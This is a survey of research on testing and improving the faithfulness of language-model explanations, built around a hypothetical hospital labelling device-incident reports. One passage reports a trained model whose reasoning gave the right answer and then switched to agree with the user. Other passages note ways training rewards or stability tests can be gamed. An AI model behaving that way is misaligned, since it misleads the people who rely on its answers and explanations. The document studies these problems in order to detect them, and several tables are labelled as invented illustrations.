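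The researchers tested three Llama models and Ministral-8B on five datasets. Llama 70B's responses continued to support its complete list of reasons for more than 90% of the texts, but the model scored only 0.06 to 0.14 out of 1 on the sufficiency of single reasons. Llama 8B scored highest on that measure, at 0.34 to 0.38, but in the second stage its responses often indicated that its list was enough and then added more reasons. Ministral scored highest on necessity, mostly because its responses called for more reasons regardless of its earlier answer.

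Some of the low scores may reflect reasonable disagreement with the premise, since several mildly hostile phrases can together make a text toxic when none would alone. The scores also depend on the models' confidence and embedding similarity, and Mothilal and colleagues had no correct scores to compare them with.

In the device queue, the federal rule lists alternative grounds for a serious injury, so "it threatened the patient's life" should be enough even if the rationale also mentions the antidote. A "malfunction" label requires all of those grounds to be absent. If a model's output states that stopped breathing is not enough for "serious injury", its rationale conflicts with its interpretation of the label. If the model passes, its reasons form a sound argument for the label, but something else may still have produced the label.

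### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Researchers disagree about whether tests like these can measure faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that they cannot, because the tests only edit text and compare the model's outputs. A model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal pathways whose results happen to agree. They conclude that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and that better evidence has to come from inside the model. Even then, they add, nobody knows how similar the two pathways would have to be for an explanation to count as faithful.

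Their experiments compared tests on 11 models and five tasks. On one task, the share of LLaMA 2 7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored 100% on a test that paraphrased its reasoning and 0% on tests that cut the reasoning short or replaced it with dots. The paraphrasing test counts an explanation as faithful if the answer stays the same, while the others count it as faithful if the answer changes, so a model that ignores every edit scores 100% on the first and 0% on the others.

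Parcalabescu and Frank also proposed a measure called CC-SHAP, which computes how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of scores. For the model that relies on "naloxone" but writes about breathing, the scores would differ sharply. They still call this a measure of self-consistency, although they consider it a step closer to the model's workings.

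*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues instead that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. LIME applies the same principle by fitting a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour around a single case. On this view, someone who can use the rationale to predict how the model will handle the next overdose report has learned the model's decision criteria, which is what most users want from an explanation.

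The dispute is partly about explanations from a different model, which gave most of the predictive benefit in that study's comparison. Parcalabescu and Frank's argument implies that such an explanation cannot report the first model's process, however well it predicts. A defender of the predictive view can answer that it still identifies the right criteria. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises the further problem that people may predict the answer from their own knowledge instead of the explanation. Comparing predictions with and without the explanation removes much of that problem, but an explanation could still improve a nurse's predictions by reminding her of something she already knew.

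Siegel and colleagues separate two questions that are often mixed up in this dispute: whether an explanation reflects how the model decides, and whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Only the first question applies to a rationale written after the answer, because that rationale can't have caused the answer.

Evidence more closely tied to how the model works has not settled the question. Zaman and Srivastava included CC-SHAP in a test where the reasons behind the model's answers were known. For rationales written after the answer, CC-SHAP gave the faithful one the better score between 35% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% by chance. The best result came from a task where the researchers' checks suggested that their edits to the model's knowledge had often failed. Simulatability and random insertion scored below 8%, mainly because both usually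 give the two explanations the same score and the researchers counted ties as failures.

The two views support different conclusions when a model passes a test. Suppose the rationales for serious injuries change correctly after 180 of 200 counterfactual edits, and they help nurses predict the model's answers to new reports. On Parcalabescu and Frank's view, the hospital can conclude that the model's answers and rationales were mostly consistent on those edits, but not that the rationales describe what produced the answers. On the predictive view, it can conclude that the rationales are faithful to the extent that they are informative about how the model treats similar reports. That conclusion is about the average case, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* acknowledges that it may be too weak for safety-critical uses that need a worst-case guarantee.

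Passing a stability test is weak evidence by itself that an explanation is faithful, because a stock phrase repeated for every input would also pass. An explanation that fails the test may still be faithful, since the model may have relied on different cues after the input was edited.

The hospital can avoid overclaiming by stating which edits its conclusion covers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithful attributions. The scores must predict the effects of a stated family of edits on a stated model, within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs edited that way. For the device queue, the hospital might report that the attributions predicted the change in probability to within 0.1 for 90% of single-finding replacements in overdose reports. That result would not cover burn reports, or overdose reports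 with two findings replaced at once.

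## Ways to improve explanations and what they cost

If the explanations for serious injuries fail these tests, the hospital can retrain the model, have it rewrite its rationales, correct the attribution scores or send doubtful reports to a person. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on only a few kinds of edit. Some remedies can raise a stability score just by making all the explanations more alike.

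### Rewarding rationales that pass the insertion test

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned the insertion test into a reward for reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. Inserting "secretly" might change the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". The reward is

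$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M = I\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $I$ is 1 if the insert changed the answer and $M$ is 1 if the rationale mentions the insert. Half of the training edits changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned the insert, or never did, would average only 0.5.

Training on single-word inserts raised the phi-CCT from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. For training on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the reported scores are 0.664 and 0.607, but the paper's text gives the same two numbers for a different experiment, so they are less certain.

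That other experiment trained the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. They got much better at this, but in their rationales they still tended to make generic statements that the word made no difference. Models therefore seem to need separate training to detect an influence and to disclose it.

The reward also made rationales shorter, especially when they did not mention the insert. A short rationale is less likely to mention something irrelevant, but it may leave out context that a reviewer needs. Cheah and colleagues did not measure how the training affected accuracy. They also took the values of $I$ from the model before training, so some may no longer have been correct by the end.

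### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded reasoning that helps another model predict the first model's answers. With cues, their method works like this:

1. Add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and run the model with and without it.
2. Give a second model, the simulator, the version with the cue and the first model's reasoning and answer. The simulator predicts the answer without the cue.
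3. If the prediction is wrong, have an untrained copy of the first model rewrite the reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
4. Train the first model towards the successful reasoning and away from the failed reasoning, then repeat.

They scored the results with the G-mean, which is the square root of the product of two shares: the cue-driven answers that the simulator correctly flagged and the other answers that it correctly left unflagged. For gpt-oss-120b, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, the simulator flagged 12% of cue-driven answers before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%.

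The best prompt, which described the test to the model, raised the G-mean of Qwen3-235B by 11 points, compared with 36 for training. Reinforcement learning without the rewriting step was slower and lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words, whereas the length hardly changed with rewriting.

The gains carried over to cues and datasets that Hase and Potts had not used in training. A smaller model trained on general exam questions went from 25% to 72% on medical questions. But training on more varied edits, such as asking the same question about a different substance, improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of four datasets, that improvement came from changes in the model's answers rather than in its reasoning.

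Cues that opposed an answer were also difficult. Training raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that opposed one, even though the training included such cues. Hase and Potts suspect that negation is the problem. In the device queue, many of the most important edits are negations, such as "The patient did not stop breathing."

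The training usually lowered accuracy by 1 or 2 points, and it did not stop the model from following cues. In one example, a user had eaten their husband's last donut and thought it was no big deal. After training, the model wrote in its reasoning that the answer would normally be "yes, it was", then switched to "no" to match the user's opinion. A hospital model that relied on a ward's writing style might likewise mention this in its explanation and keep doing it. Hase and Potts also warn that giving too much weight to helpful reasoning can make cues influence more answers, because those answers give the model more chances to earn the reward.

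### Mentioning edits or reporting reasons

A model could do well in both kinds of training by learning to comment on anything that looks inserted. The limited transfer between kinds of edit suggests that models partly do this. After Cheah and colleagues trained Llama on single words, its phi-CCT on hints was only 0.178. Qwen showed no transfer from single words to hints, and neither model showed transfer in the other direction. Hase and Potts found no transfer between cues and their more varied edits. When they put the cue only in the second version of the question, the model had to guess which cue to discuss.

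There is better evidence that training can connect a model's explanations to its own behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B to say how its answer would change without a cue, using correct responses worked out before training. Training changed some of the model's behaviour, so some of those responses became out of date. In these cases, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for exam questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. A model that had only imitated its training data would have matched the old behaviour more often.

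This happened only when the training also penalised changes in the model's ordinary answers. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better. The questions also named the cue, whereas a model writing a rationale for an incident report has to find the important facts unaided. Results were weaker and mixed when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations rather than predict the effects of named edits.

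A hospital should therefore train on edits to findings, treatments and outcomes instead of random adverbs, and reserve some kinds of edit for testing. Hase and Potts mostly used 1,000 training questions per dataset, so the hospital would also have to deliberately collect serious-injury reports for training, as it does for testing.

### Having the model revise its rationale

Self-critique revises the explanation without changing the model or its answer. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025), a model answers a question, explains the answer, receives feedback and rewrites the explanation up to three times. The feedback is either the model's own written critique or a list of the five input words that mattered most, obtained by asking the model or by computing attributions.

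They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three datasets, using the insertion test:

| Method | Average share of unfaithful rationales |
|---|---|
| First rationale | 54.8% |
| Most typical of 20 sampled rationales | 49.7% |
| Rewritten after a written critique | 47.6% |
| Rewritten with important words chosen by the model | 37.2% |
| Rewritten with important words from attention scores | 36.0% |

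Asking the model which words were important worked almost as well as computing them, so this remedy is practical for a hospital that can only exchange text with the model. Most of the improvement came in the first round.

However, the insertion test was the only measure of faithfulness, and it favours this method because the rewritten rationales were longer and the feedback listed words for the model to include. If "secretly" is on the list, the new rationale will probably mention it and pass. Wang and Atanasova did not check whether the rationales also left out words that had no effect, which the phi-CCT would test. A hospital could check this by running both tests on the rewritten rationales.

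### Correcting the attribution scores

To reduce missingness bias in LIME and SHAP scores, Sridhar and colleagues proposed a correction called MCal, which adjusts the model's raw label scores $z$ with a linear formula:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

With four labels, the table of weights $W$ has 16 numbers and $b$ has four. The tester masks words in many reports and fits these 20 numbers so that the corrected label matches the one the model gave the full report. LIME or SHAP then uses the corrected outputs. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each level of masking.

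MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the model did, though retraining worked better on brain scans. On those scans, it also made LIME and SHAP better at picking out features that were enough to support the model's prediction. The study did not test whether explanations became more stable under paraphrase.

The fitting target could cause problems in a rare class because it stays "serious injury" even if the mask hides both "stopped breathing" and "naloxone", leaving little evidence for that label. If 98% of the reports used for fitting have other labels, the correction will mostly suit those labels. The tester should fit the correction on a balanced sample and check it separately on the serious injury reports.

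### Balancing the data behind an explanation

SHAP explains how a prediction differs from the average prediction for a set of background cases. Suppose the model's average probability of "serious injury" is 0.80 for real serious injuries and 0.01 for other reports. If 2% of the background reports are serious injuries, the average is 0.026, and the pump report's scores must add up to 0.91 − 0.026, or 0.884. If half are serious injuries, the average is 0.405, and the scores for the same report and model add up to 0.505.

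Liu, Ning and colleagues tried this in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022), using tabular records of intensive-care patients, 8.8% of whom had died. With the original background data, 14 points on their plots broke the general pattern, such as an age score that did not fit the trend of risk rising with age. Raising the share of deaths in the background data to 50% removed 11 of those 14 points.

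Two more points disappeared when they also balanced the set of patients being explained. But a patient's SHAP scores do not depend on which other patients are in that set, so those two may just have been left out of the smaller sample. The last point seemed to be a genuinely unusual patient.

The ROC-AUC of a model built on the three variables that SHAP ranked highest also rose slightly, from 0.733 to 0.747. The study did not measure stability, and having fewer odd points is not clearly an improvement for a rare class, where an odd score may be correct.

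*K-IPO* (Tyrovolas, Sofotasios and colleagues, 2026) changes the training data instead. Like SMOTE, it adds synthetic rare cases to tabular data, but it accepts a batch only if the ranking of features by importance stays close to the original, as measured by Kendall's tau. If a batch fails, K-IPO splits it into smaller pieces and tests those.

K-IPO had the best or joint-best tau on all 20 datasets, as expected, since it rejects batches that lower tau too far. More usefully, its models' top features agreed best with separate measures of importance on 15 datasets, and it had the highest balanced accuracy on 9. Tyrovolas and colleagues tuned K-IPO for each dataset but ran the other methods with default settings, so the comparison favours K-IPO. K-IPO took 9.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.1 for SMOTE.

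K-IPO preserves the original ranking even if that ranking is wrong. If a feature looks important only by coincidence, K-IPO tends to keep it ranked as important. The method also preserves a ranking for the whole dataset, which does not guarantee a stable explanation for any one patient.

### How averaging can erase the unusual case

Averaging attributions over several versions of a report reduces random variation. If a word's score has a standard deviation of 0.10 across paraphrases, the average over 25 independent paraphrases has a standard deviation of 0.02. For a report as long as the pump report, this takes about 625 model runs instead of 25.

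Averaging over different reports is riskier. Suppose an infusion pump's battery burns a patient, and the four most similar reports in the queue are all about overdoses:

| Evidence | Score in the burn report | Average in the four overdose reports | Average over all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Overdose | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The averaged explanation gives an overdose as the main reason, although this patient had no overdose. It is also very stable. If a paraphrase lowers the burn's score from 0.60 to 0.50, the average moves by only 0.02. Averaging distorts the explanation less for a common malfunction, which has plenty of close matches, than for an unusual injury in a rare class, which may have none.

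Averaging over retrained copies of a model has a similar problem. If four copies rely on "stopped breathing" but the copy that labels the hospital's reports relies on "naloxone", the averaged explanation will favour "stopped breathing", which is wrong for the copy in use. Averaging over explanation methods may not even improve stability. In the frost study, an ensemble of three methods was less stable than DeepLIFT alone.

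Rationales can lose detail in the same way. Choosing the most typical of 20 rationales discards the one that mentions an unusual fact, even if that fact decided the label. A template such as "The report describes serious harm" removes the details of every case.

### What each remedy needs

Some model providers return only text, without probabilities or any way to train the model. This rules out most of the remedies:

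| Remedy | What it needs | Possible with text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on insertions or simulated answers | Ability to train the model | No |
| Self-critique, with the model choosing the words | Text | Yes |
| Self-critique, with computed attributions | Access to the model's internals | No |
| MCal | Label scores or probabilities | No |
| Averaging attributions over paraphrases or neighbours | Probabilities | No |
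| Averaging over retrained models | Probabilities and ability to train | No |
| Choosing the most typical rationale | Several sampled rationales | Yes |
| Balanced SHAP background | Probabilities and labelled cases | No |
| K-IPO | Tabular data and ability to train | No |
| Human review | Labels for paraphrased reports | Yes |

### When to accept a remedy

The hospital should accept a remedy only if stability rises and responsiveness does not fall. It should measure both on edits that played no part in developing the remedy, including some of a different kind, and require the rare class to pass separately. These invented results show why:

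| Remedy | Overlap of cited facts after paraphrase, serious injuries | Correct changes after counterfactual edits, serious injuries | Correct changes, other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 78% | 80% |
| Template | 0.98 | 10% | 10% |
| Most typical rationale | 0.72 | 66% | 80% |
| Self-critique | 0.68 | 80% | 81% |

The template fails easily. Choosing the most typical rationale lowers responsiveness by 12 points for serious injuries, although responsiveness across the whole queue falls only from 80.0% to 79.7%.

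Self-critique is the only candidate left, but the hospital still has to allow for chance. Suppose the hospital tested one counterfactual edit on each of 200 serious-injury reports, and self-critique corrected 16 rationales but introduced errors into 12. That is a net gain of 4 rationales, or 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +7 points. If the hospital had decided beforehand to tolerate a loss of up to 5 points, self-critique would pass, because the interval excludes a larger loss. With only 20 reports and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −14 to +18 points, which is too wide to support a decision.

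Retraining can also change the model's labels, so the hospital should recheck accuracy and the answer flip rate for each class. It has to measure responsiveness against the new model's behaviour, because explanations that were right about the old model may no longer hold.

### Sending unstable reports to a person

With human review, the hospital doesn't have to repair every explanation. It paraphrases each report five times, labels all the versions and sends the report to a nurse if the label changes too often. The nurse also reads every report labelled "serious injury", even if the label is stable, because false alarms and wrong reasons matter most in those reports.

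Take the earlier queue of 10,000 reports, in which the model misses 50 of the 200 serious injuries and raises 50 false alarms. In this queue, 1,060 reports have small margins, and a paraphrase changes their labels 55% of the time, compared with 5% for the rest. The earlier flip rates imply that they include 82% of the missed injuries and 32% of the reports labelled "serious injury". If the five paraphrases of a report behave independently, the workload is:

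| Paraphrases that must change the label | Unstable reports | Other reports labelled "serious injury" | Total to read | Hours at 5 minutes each | Missed injuries that reach the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 3,063 | 106 | 3,169 | 264 | 42 of 50 |
| At least 2 | 1,123 | 141 | 1,264 | 105 | 36 of 50 |
| At least 3 | 639 | 162 | 801 | 67 | 24 of 50 |

Reading the whole queue would take 833 hours. Requiring two changes instead of one saves 159 hours but misses six more injuries. The hospital has to decide whether that is acceptable. The system also needs 50,000 extra model runs, plus the work of writing the paraphrases. A bad paraphrase does less harm here than in a stability test, because it usually leads a nurse to read a report unnecessarily.

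The nurse should choose a label before seeing the model's rationale, because a fluent rationale could lead the nurse to abandon a correct first impression. In Hong and Roth's study, seeing explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

With the two-change rule, the nurse never sees 14 missed injuries because their wrong labels are stable. A random check of 500 of the 8,736 unread reports would probably find one at most. If the hospital has access to the model's probabilities, it can improve its chances of finding them by sampling more heavily from reports where "serious injury" scored fairly high.
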